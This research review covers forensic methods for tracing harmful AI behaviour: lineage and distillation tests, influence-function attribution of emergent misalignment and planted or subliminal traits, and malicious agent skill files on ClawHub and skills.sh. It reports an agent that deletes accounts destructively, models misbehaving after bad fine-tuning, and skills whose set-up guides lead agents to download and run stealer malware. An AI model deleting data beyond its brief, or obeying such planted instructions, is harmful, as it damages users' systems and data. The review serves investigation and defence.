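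The main obstacle is that the test needs a record of the order of the training data. The developer must either run the test itself or disclose the order of at least part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The tester also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, though rough estimates from its replies can be enough. When only some of the suspect's text is available, Kuditipudi and colleagues repeat the last part of the original model's training on reshuffled data and check whether the text is more probable under the original. For very small models, 320 tokens were enough, but the test lost its power after even modest fine-tuning of the suspect.

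A low p-value shows only that a model depends on the training run, and a student trained on the outputs of that run's model depends on it too. In the hypothetical case, the developer of the open-weight model could probably show that both A's model and B's student derive from it. Linking B's student to A's model would require knowing the order of A's fine-tuning examples. If A used only 150 examples, as Dang and colleagues did, correlations of the usual size would be too small to distinguish from noise.

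*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes another black-box test, which needs no training data. The tester picks 40 multiple-choice questions to which the source model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives, then counts how often the suspect gives the same wrong answers. Across 770 pairs of public models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues count some distilled variants as relatives, so a positive result may not show how the models are related. They didn't test suspects altered to evade detection, and evasion could be easy because the questions come from a public set.

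### Choosing among many candidates

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, an investigator who tests 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about ten. The suspect model may also have several real ancestors, such as a base model and an intermediate fine-tune. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2026) addresses both problems by testing the candidates together and returning a set of likely ancestors, which may be empty.

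In one version, they give the suspect and every candidate up to 100,000 unfinished sentences and record which token each model predicts next. They then test the hypothesis that all candidates are equally far from the suspect. To see how close the nearest candidate would come by chance, they repeatedly shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each sentence. If the nearest candidate is significantly closer than chance would explain, they move it into the set and test the remaining candidates the same way. They stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

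In tests on 455 public models with up to 3 billion parameters, where two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both ancestors in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the probability of missing any true ancestor falls to α or below, a rate the investigator chooses (5% here).

This 5% applies only to missed ancestors. It doesn't limit how many unrelated models get into the set, so it isn't the chance that the set names an innocent company. Even for missed ancestors, the guarantee needs enough prompts, and with too few the sets fell short of the promised rate. In the procedure, α is the cutoff for adding another model, so a higher α produces larger sets. When true ancestors were present, raising α made misses rarer, whereas raising an allowance for misses would be expected to make them more common. The method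 is best used for screening, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, with more resource-intensive checks on the models it returns.

Models from the same family are the most likely to be wrongly included in the set, because they resemble the tested model without being its ancestors. In the hypothetical case, the set for B's student would probably include A's model. Under Qiu and colleagues' definition, this would be an error because the student's weights do not derive from A's model, even though A's model is the teacher.

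### Finding the teacher

The probability a student model assigns to each candidate teacher's text is a poor way to identify the actual teacher, because some models write text that any model can easily predict. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by using an earlier version of the student as a reference, ideally one from before the distillation.

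Each candidate teacher answers the same prompts. Let ℓ_S be the student's average loss per token on a candidate's answer (the less probable the answer, the higher the loss), and let ℓ_R be the reference version's loss on the same answer. The score is ℓ_R − ℓ_S, which measures how much easier the answer became to predict from the reference version to the student. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher.

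In controlled tests with 19 students, three teachers and four candidates, the method found the right teacher every time. The student's loss without a reference never identified two of the three teachers. Rawat and colleagues then tested seven released models whose developers said they were trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of thought before its answer. The method picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven models, but it failed for all seven when Rawat and colleagues hid the reasoning and used only the final answers. Several closed models show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so the method may not work when one of them is the teacher.

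The seven-out-of-seven result is also limited because all seven students had the same teacher and the task assumed that this teacher was among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which returns no teacher unless the leading candidate beats the runner-up by a set margin on two different sets of prompts. This test identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of six of the seven released models. In the controlled tests, it detected all 12 students of the two reasoning teachers but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which does not write out its reasoning as those two do.

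The open-weight model that B's student started from would be an excellent reference for an investigator. But if A's model writes plans of about ten words, as Dang and colleagues' teachers did, it resembles the Llama teacher more than DeepSeek-R1, so the method might well miss it.

An earlier version of the student isn't always available, and the student may have had more training since the distillation. For these cases, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCOUT, which needs only text from the student and the candidates. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, so it compares how models build sentences rather than what they write about. It averages the counts for each candidate to form a profile, then removes patterns that all the candidates use about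 equally often.

SCOUT then measures how far the student's answers are from each profile. Some candidates write in a generic style that is close to everyone's, so SCOUT subtracts the other candidates' distance from the same profile and divides by the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest result is the most likely teacher. If the runner-up's result is nearly as low, SCOUT abstains.

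Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT picked DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for all 12, on conversation prompts as well as mathematics. Rawat and colleagues' method also got all 12 right on mathematics when its reference was the student before distillation, but at most four on either set of conversation prompts. When the reference was the distilled student, it got only three right on mathematics, because the comparison then measures what changed after distillation. An investigator who chooses the wrong reference could therefore clear the true teacher by mistake.

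SCOUT had to name a candidate for each of these 12 models. Jang and colleagues let it abstain only in tests on newly distilled students. In those tests, it detected 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation, and it named no candidate when they removed the teacher from the list. It is unknown how reliably it would abstain for a model with a longer history. Abstaining also doesn't rule out the candidates, because Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can make the earlier teacher unrecoverable.

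SCOUT's accuracy also drops sharply when the candidates include models closely related to the teacher. This would be a serious problem in the hypothetical case, where the obvious candidates are all fine-tunes of one open-weight model.

### From ancestry to the harmful trait

Even if the tests establish that B trained its student on the outputs of A's model, they don't show that the tendency to delete came from A. The tests detect remembered training text, wrong answers to quiz questions or habits of sentence structure, none of which is related to deletion. Dang and colleagues' harmless and destructive teachers wrote in the same style, so a test based on style could show that a student learned from such a teacher without showing whether the teacher was destructive.

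The tendency could instead have come from the open-weight model, from other examples in B's training data, or from distillation itself.

The method in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the behaviour. For each sentence that a distilled model writes, they compute its probability, in the same context, under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. They call a sentence shared if all three probabilities are nearly equal, teacher-originated if the teacher's is much higher than the original student's, and student-originated in the reverse case. In the remaining cases, the teacher and the original student roughly agree but the distilled student differs from them. They call these sentences boosted, because distillation has usually made them more probable.

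In tests on science and mathematics questions, most sentences were teacher-originated or boosted. An investigator could apply the same method to the student's decision to delete an account. If A's model assigns the deletion a much higher probability than the open-weight model does, this suggests the decision came from A. If only the student assigns it a high probability, it looks more like a side effect of distillation. However, nobody has shown that the labels are reliable for harmful actions, and a match in probabilities can't rule out that A and B both trained on the same bad examples.

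A stronger approach is to test several related models for the trait itself. The investigator would give the same ambiguous tasks, tools and system prompt to the suspected ancestor, its siblings (other models made from the same parent) and the descendant. The investigator would then compare how often each deletes.

| Ancestor | Siblings | Descendant | Likeliest origin of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
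| High | Low | High | The ancestor's own training |
| High | High | High | The shared parent |
| Low | Low | High | The descendant's own training |

In the hypothetical case, the ancestor is A's model, the siblings are other fine-tunes of the open-weight model, and the descendant is B's student. The investigator should also test the open-weight model and, as in the deletion experiment, use students of other teachers as controls.

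Using siblings from a public catalogue takes less work than training new control students but gives weaker evidence, because the siblings differ from A's model in many ways besides the deletion examples. A low rate in one sibling proves little, but if ten siblings with varied training all have low rates while A's model and B's student both have high ones, coincidence is unlikely. The last row of the table needs particular care because an ancestor may show the trait only under a certain trigger or system prompt, and so appear harmless in the test.

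### When the true ancestor is not among the candidates

A method that always picks one of the candidate models will pick the wrong one if the true source is not among them. The wrong candidate may even score clearly higher than the others, for example because it learned from the same teacher as the student.

Methods that can decline to answer do better, but not always. When Rawat and colleagues removed DeepSeek-R1 from the candidates, their stricter test made no accusation for any of the seven released models. However, they had set the test's margin using other students of DeepSeek-R1. In the controlled experiments, when they set the margin without any of the teacher's students and then removed the teacher from the candidates, the test falsely accused another model in 5 of 19 cases. An investigator who doesn't know the teacher is in the same position as in these controlled experiments. Qiu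 and colleagues' procedure should return an empty set when the true ancestor is missing, and it usually did, but they filled the pool with randomly chosen unrelated models. A real pool is likely to contain relatives of the missing ancestor.

An investigator can therefore claim only that a model is the closest of those tested, and should list the models tested. This matters most for private models. If A has withdrawn its model since B used it, no collection of current models will include it. The closest match may well be another fine-tune of the open-weight model that A started from, made by a company that had nothing to do with the loss.

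## Tracing a behaviour to training examples and training steps

Lineage tests can connect B's student to A's model, but they don't show which part of B's training made the student prefer deletion. If B kept its training data, an investigator can look for the examples that caused this preference, or for the stage of training when it appeared. Researchers call this training-data attribution.

### Retraining without the suspected examples

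The most direct test is to remove the suspected examples, train the model again in the same way, and see whether the behaviour weakens. The investigator also needs control models, trained after removing the same number of random examples, to show how much of the change comes from having less data.

An investigator would need very roughly 100 retrained students and 100 controls to reliably detect a 10-point change in destruction rate, if the variation among Dang and colleagues' three students is typical. Those students' rates had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Training this many models is feasible because each student trains on at most a few hundred short plans.

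Testing every example separately takes far more training runs than testing a filtered dataset. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models for each filtered dataset they tested. At that rate, leaving out each of their 5,900 examples in turn would have taken 70,800 runs. For a large model, even one run is too expensive if the suspected text was in the pre-training data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes leave-one-out retraining as typically infeasible.

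Leave-one-out retraining can also miss a cause. If fifty examples each teach the same habit, removing any one of them may change nothing. Researchers therefore usually rank the examples with an estimate that takes little compute, then remove the top-ranked ones as a group and retrain to test whether the group made a difference.

### Influence functions

The best-known estimate of a training example's effect is the influence function, which predicts how a trained model would change if that example had slightly more weight in training. Koh and Liang brought it from statistics into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation.

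1. Training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples, (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead.
2. At the minimum the gradient is zero: (1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0. This has to stay true as ε changes, so the weights must move with it.
3. Differentiate with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change of the weights in each direction.
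4. Solve for the movement of the weights: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Choose a number φ(θ) that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful response. By the chain rule, the influence of z on the behaviour is

I(z) = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive score means giving z more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in φ is −I(z)/n. If φ is instead the loss on the harmful response, the meaning of the sign reverses, because a lower loss means a more probable response. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) adds a minus sign to correct for this, so a positive score can have opposite meanings in two tools.

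Suppose a model has a single weight θ, its probability of deleting an account, and five training examples. Two have the label z = 1 (delete) and three have z = 0 (suspend). With the loss ½(θ − z)², training sets θ to the average label, 0.4. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of φ is also 1 because φ is θ. The gradient of the loss on a delete example is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so its influence is 0.6. Removing it should change θ by −0.6/5 = −0.12, to 0.28. Retraining on the other four examples gives 0.25. A suspend example has an influence of −0.4, and removing it should raise θ to 0.48, compared with 0.5 after retraining. The estimated changes have the right sign but are too small, because removing one example in five is a large change. In this model the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

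The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither is true of a language model. The Hessian is also too large to compute directly, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC, an approximation that treats layers separately and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. Kowal and colleagues estimate those matrices from 5,000 training examples and use only the attention layers.

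A cruder shortcut replaces H with the identity matrix. The score then measures only whether a training step on the example would move the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. Many researchers use the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their size.

Researchers disagree about whether these methods work on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights may not correspond to a change in its behaviour. Later work has had better results, but they depend heavily on the behaviour and the model.

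### Emergent misalignment

The usual test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues found this in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code.

When fine-tuning produces a broad behaviour that appears in none of the training examples, it is difficult to attribute that behaviour to particular examples. A model fine-tuned on bad career advice may give dangerous answers about an overdose, but a search of its fine-tuning data for overdoses would find nothing. The model may have answered the same questions well before fine-tuning, so comparing the two versions shows that the fine-tuning mattered but not which examples did.

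Some of the cause may still lie in the parent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning amplifies internal features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation, which the model already had from pre-training. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. As far as their summary shows, they did not retrain a model without those documents, so the evidence that the web text contributes to misbehaviour is weaker than the evidence that the features do.

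Kowal and colleagues changed what the influence function measures. The standard version estimates which training examples made a particular harmful response more probable, and it tends to return those that share words or topics with it. For a response about revenge that also mentioned privacy and speech laws, the top-ranked topics included legal terms and tax relief. Their method, Concept Influence, instead sets φ to the strength of a chosen direction v in the model's activations, such as one corresponding to an "evil" persona. For the same response, it returned examples about criminality, conspiracy theories and oppression.

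They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful: political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics with wrong answers. In every setting, removing the top-ranked examples and retraining reduced the trait substantially. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a worse model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and about ten times higher after training on the selected part.

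Concept Influence is about as slow as an ordinary influence function. A simpler method scores each example by how strongly its activations point along v, without computing gradients, and was 20 times faster. It often worked just as well, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the errors have little obvious connection to evil. An investigator trying to trace a broad tendency to an unlikely-looking source should therefore not rely on the fast method alone.

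Half of each dataset was openly bad, so a person or a content filter could have found many of the same examples. Paulo and colleagues set a harder test in which every example was bad advice. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on wrong advice about careers, cars or education, then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. A second model judged the answers and rated about 45% of those from the model trained on career advice as misaligned.

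| Career examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a content classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to the same classifier | about 47% |

The ranking therefore contains causal information that the classifier missed. But removing the 20% of examples ranked as most important left the model almost as misaligned as before. Training on only 5% of the bad advice produced a misalignment rate of up to 60% with one choice of examples and 20% with another. So the top-ranked examples had more effect than the others but were far from necessary. If several suppliers had contributed bad advice, each could truthfully say that the model would have become misaligned without its share.

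The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model, with different seeds, had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the other two datasets. Correlations were not clearly higher between models from the same family. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using scores from Qwen or Llama models, the effect was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. An investigator who lacks access to the model that did the harm therefore can't safely substitute a similar one.

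Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples have more influence than others. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. This is a serious gap when deciding who was at fault, because a company can hardly be blamed for failing to remove an example if nobody can say what made it worse than thousands of other flawed examples.

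### Attribution in a real training pipeline

All of these datasets were built to cause harm. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints. The model refused certain harmful requests but complied with some of them if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, 7.6% of its responses were harmful. The fault appeared during preference training, in which the model learns from 378,341 pairs of responses to favour one response in each pair.

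Xiao and Aranguri calculated the difference in activations between the two responses in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference resembled the change from refusal to compliance. Many top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, favouring a harmful answer over a refusal. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining lowered the rate of harmful responses to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% after removing 30,000 random pairs. Ranking the pairs with a gradient method gave a lower rate than their ranking when they removed 3,000 pairs (3.8% against 5.1%), but a higher rate when they removed 30,000 (5.8% against 2.9%). Their ranking cost about $30 in computing time, and the gradient ranking about $320.

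They also traced the fault to the models that had written the data. Twenty language models had supplied the responses, and some appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs. Dropping the data from the four most over-represented models lowered the harmful rate to as little as 1.2%. An investigator of B's student would want a finding close to this one, about a teacher rather than single sentences. The result doesn't put the fault on those four models alone, because another model had graded the responses and the developer's pipeline had accepted its grades. They could run this test only because the developer had published everything needed to retrain.

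### Finding the rollout that taught a behaviour

The examples so far existed before training began. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples during training. It writes responses, receives a reward for each, updates its weights, and writes the next batch with the new weights. Each response, or sequence of actions, is called a rollout. Removing one rollout changes an update and all the data the model generates afterwards.

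*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the influence function to this setting by following a small change through later updates. Removing a rollout z initially changes the weights by Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate and b is the number of examples in the update. Each later update multiplies Δ by roughly I − ηH, where H is now the Hessian for that update's data. From the next round on, a further term accounts for the changed data.

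They checked the estimates on two simulated walking robots by removing groups of data and retraining over two rounds. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.2, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler gradient method. Leaving out the term for changed data made almost no difference. The estimates helped them discard unhelpful data and train faster, but a correlation of 0.2 is far too weak to justify blaming a particular rollout. Some rollouts also looked harmful when judged by the next update but turned out to be beneficial several rounds later.

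In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution for a language model by planting a behaviour whose source was known. The test kit is called BehaviorTrace.

1. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first trains on ten examples that link the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the nonsense word "QZXBT".
2. It then goes through 1,000 steps of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt (here four) and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average.
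3. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses are eligible for a bonus, which they receive if they contain QZXBT. The rollouts that received the bonus are the known cause.
4. Several attribution methods rank all the rollouts. If there are N true causes, the score is the share of true causes among the top N.

Retraining confirmed the cause in an earlier, similar set-up, where the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the rate of QZXBT on test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, and removing the same number of random rollouts did not change the rate. In the first run, the rate was still about 65% after the boosted rollouts were removed, so the ten initial examples probably also contributed substantially.

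The attribution methods at first seem to succeed. The table shows their scores when they had one gradient for each training step.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| All steps, size of gradient only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| All steps, chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Early steps that changed the model, similarity | 47.3% | 45.1% | 46.0% |
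| Early steps that changed the model, chance | 47.2% | 46.8% | 43.2% |

But ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, did about as well. In GRPO, a group of responses that all earn the same reward produces no update. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps that contained boosted rollouts tended to have larger gradients, whatever the bonus was for. Among the early steps that changed the model, no method did much better than chance, so the methods had found when the model was learning but not which rollouts taught it the word. Low scores were partly inevitable, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient and even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only 55–58%.

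Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The logs contained only hashes of the original responses, so this test used new responses generated from a checkpoint saved at step 100. Given two responses to the same prompt, a method had to rank the one containing QZXBT above the one without it, and guessing would succeed half the time. By step 100, 82–93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned them did at least as well as every gradient method.

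After correcting for this, similarity to the behaviour's gradient ranked 48.6%, 62.4% and 62.9% of pairs correctly in the three runs, while gradient size ranked 72.6%, 52.4% and 73.7% correctly. When Nautiyal drew new responses from the second model, similarity's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 52.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. An investigator could therefore implicate a set of rollouts, then clear them after repeating the same method on the same model.

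One consistent result was that the gradient of the QZXBT token alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for producing the word in real responses, with cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. When Nautiyal used an artificial response beginning with QZXBT for the comparison instead, the cosines were zero or negative. This suggests scoring the few words that show a behaviour, in the context where it occurs, rather than whole responses.

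These results come from one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. Nautiyal tested only one gradient method on separate rollouts, at a single checkpoint. A text search for QZXBT would also have found nearly all the true causes, so the experiment can't show how useful attribution is when the cause looks nothing like the behaviour. Still, failure on such an easy case is discouraging, because a harmful habit such as deleting too readily has no unique word to search for.

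If the developer has saved checkpoints, testing each one on the same tasks is a simpler way to find when a behaviour appeared. That date may mislead, though, if earlier training made the behaviour possible. In Nautiyal's experiment, the tests might show the word becoming common during reinforcement learning, but the ten examples that allowed this came earlier.

### Traits passed on subliminally

Attribution scores might help with subliminal learning even though reading the data does not, because they depend on how an example affects the weights rather than on what it says. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). They used number sequences to pass animal preferences to student models, with three animals for each of three models (from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families). They then scored the training data with EK-FAC and two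 gradient-similarity methods, and retrained students on different parts of it.

The best results were impressive. For a Qwen model with a preference for dogs, the 30% of number sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest produced the full effect. For elephants, the ranking worked much less well. To compare all nine cases, Weckbecker and colleagues trained one student on the top tenth of the data and another on the bottom tenth, and divided the difference in preference by the total effect of training on everything. A value of 0 means that the ranking was useless. When they ranked whole sequences, EK-FAC's value was statistically indistinguishable from 0 in three of the nine cases, and almost every method failed on OLMo for animals other than dogs. (Some of the OLMo runs had not finished.)

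Ranking single tokens worked better, with values for EK-FAC between 0.25 and 1.30. This fits earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the trait is passed on mainly through divergence tokens, where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. These made up about a tenth of the tokens and were scattered over many sequences, so averaging over a whole sequence can hide the signal. Divergence tokens were usually a better guide than EK-FAC, but finding them requires other teachers that differ only in the trait. In some cases the tokens with the lowest EK-FAC scores passed on the preference as well as those with the highest, and Weckbecker and colleagues don't know why.

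Attribution can sometimes find the data that carried a subliminal trait, but an investigator can't know in advance whether it will work in a given case, and can only check by retraining. The experiment also covered animal preferences in number sequences, and there seems to be no published test of these methods on an agent's tendency to take harmful actions.

Even a perfect ranking of B's training data would show only which plans mattered most, not whether A's fine-tuning gave them their effect, because all the plans came from A's model. Testing that would require control students, as in the deletion experiment. Attribution would be more useful if B had mixed data from several teachers. The investigator could then compare the teachers' shares of the top-ranked plans, as Xiao and Aranguri did, and retrain B without each teacher's data in turn. Weckbecker and colleagues gave each student only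 one teacher, so it is unknown whether this would work for a subliminal trait.

Ranking the surviving plans also can't reveal any effect of the plans that B's filter removed. An investigator who has the discarded plans can add harmless plans from another model for the missing tasks and retrain.

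## How skill files and shared tools spread, and how copies are traced

B's student passed its method to C's agent as a text file, which is usually easier to trace than a tendency in a model's weights. But people copy and edit skill files freely, and the account that published a file may not belong to its author or to the person who made it harmful.

### From first draft to installed copy

A person writes a skill file, or an agent extracts one from past tasks. The author uploads it to a registry or puts it in a public code repository. Other people install it, copy it into their own repositories, edit the copies and sometimes publish them under new names, while the author may keep revising the original. A few months later, an investigator may find dozens of versions, only one of which was on the machine where the harm happened.

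The best record of these revisions is a repository's commit history, which stores each saved change with its date. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, collected such histories from GitHub. They found 296,051 candidate files, then removed duplicates and skills with three or fewer commits. This left 84,200 skills with 750,898 commits, or about nine each. The average for all skills is presumably lower, since the filter removed rarely changed ones. Even in this sample, most skills received little maintenance, and frequent changes were concentrated in a small group of complex skills tied to particular software projects.

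A commit history shows what changed, but an author's stated reason for a change is weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues ran security scanners on skills before and after changes meant to improve security, and the measured risk fell in only a small fraction of cases. Scanners can miss real improvements, but an investigator shouldn't assume that a commit labelled as a security fix fixed anything. An author's name inside the file is no more reliable, because anyone who copies the file can keep or replace the name.

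Copying is common enough to cause trouble. In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,353 repositories of skills and 7,508 repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside programs. The repositories held 100,011 tools and skills in total. The researchers compared repositories using two measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words and symbols that two packages share, divided by the number found in either. ssdeep compares fingerprints of pieces of the files. The researchers then read a sample of 100 pairs from each group. Among the tool repositories, 60% of the pairs with high Jaccard similarity and 85% of the pairs with high ssdeep similarity were real clones.

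These are shares of the pairs that already looked suspicious, so they don't mean that most tools are copies. High similarity scores are often misleading, since 40% of the pairs with high Jaccard similarity were not clones. Over three quarters of the tools in the study retrieve data or call another service, and programs that do the same job need similar code for logging in and handling errors.

Cloning also makes it harder to decide who was at fault. A copy keeps the defects the original had when it was copied, and later repairs to the original don't change the copy. The original author may therefore have fixed a dangerous instruction months before someone else's copy caused harm.

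### Three hundred malicious skills from one account

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands and open files. Its users install skills from a registry called ClawHub. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

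VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, had by then analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that all 314 skills it had analysed from one account were malicious. One of them, "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from another site before using the skill. On a Mac, that program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

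The registry's records were good evidence that one account had published all 314 skills, but they could not show who controlled the account. Researchers couldn't identify anyone from the malware either, because criminals can buy access to Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month. They therefore grouped skills by the servers the skills used. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and attributed 335 of them to one campaign. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills target openclaw users* lists 386 skills, presumably including some that Koi found, that were published between 31 January and 2 February and used the same server.

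A shared server is weak evidence of a shared author. OpenSourceMalware's *malicious clawhub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 37 skills that directed users to one malicious website, and three skills from a second account that directed users to the same site. The second account could have belonged to the same attacker or to another customer of the same malware service. It is no safer to infer different authors from different channels. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put another publisher's skills in a separate cluster because they sent stolen keys through Telegram, but one attacker can use two channels.

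It was also hard to tell who had copied from whom. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillTrace* that registries list copies as separate entries, just as they do independent work. A publisher who uploads an edited copy therefore looks like the skill's original author unless someone compares the copy with older skills.

*OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that ClawHub now computes a hash of every skill, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. ClawHub looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database, submits unknown skills for scanning, and rescans all active skills daily. If C had kept the hash of the file it installed, it could later prove which version it had. But the hash covers only the package, so if the instructions send an agent to a web address, the program at that address can change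 without changing the hash.

Uninstalling a suspected skill to see whether the harm stops can also mislead. Unit 42 found that some of the ClawHub skills set up scheduled tasks that kept the attacker's connection alive after the user removed the skill. An investigator who saw the harm continue might wrongly clear the skill that caused it.

### Copies that became malicious after people installed them

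The second case happened on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs how an attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and changed the copies once they had begun to attract installs.

| Date in 2026 | What the attacker's repository contained | What skills.sh displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | A full copy of the Paperclip project | No installs yet |
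| 5 July | Skill files identical to the originals | 2,264 installs of one skill |
| 6 July | Malicious code in the server program, skill files still clean | No recorded change |
| 11 July | A malicious set-up guide in seven places | Eighth on the daily trending list, 46,600 installs across six skills |
| 30 July | Malicious code that also ran during installation | Still trending late in the month |
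| 2 August | Removed by GitHub | Over 1.7 million installs before removal |

The evidence about the copier was much better in this case. The attacker had committed the whole project in bulk under an organisation name close to the real one. The commit history showed that Paperclip's developers had written most of each skill and that the attacker's account had later added the dangerous set-up guide. Someone who saw only the finished files might have blamed the developers. The history again led to an account rather than an identified person.

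The history also showed when the malicious change was made. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July received clean files, but the install counter combined those installs with later ones. It also counted repeat installs and combined the totals for several related skills, so Zenity Labs could not say how many people the attack had affected. If an agent's own log records a skill's name without a version or hash, an install on 8 July likewise looks the same as one on 12 July.

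Even an exact record of which skill the agent called could have pointed to the wrong file, because the main skill files described ordinary tasks and the malicious command was in the set-up guide. An agent opened this guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and several skills led there through another skill. An agent following the guide would download a program, run it and delete it, so an affected computer might no longer have contained the program. Zenity Labs obtained copies by running the skills in a test environment while the attacker's server was still active.

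Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of the report, but this didn't remove copies on users' machines. The researchers warned that users had to delete those themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

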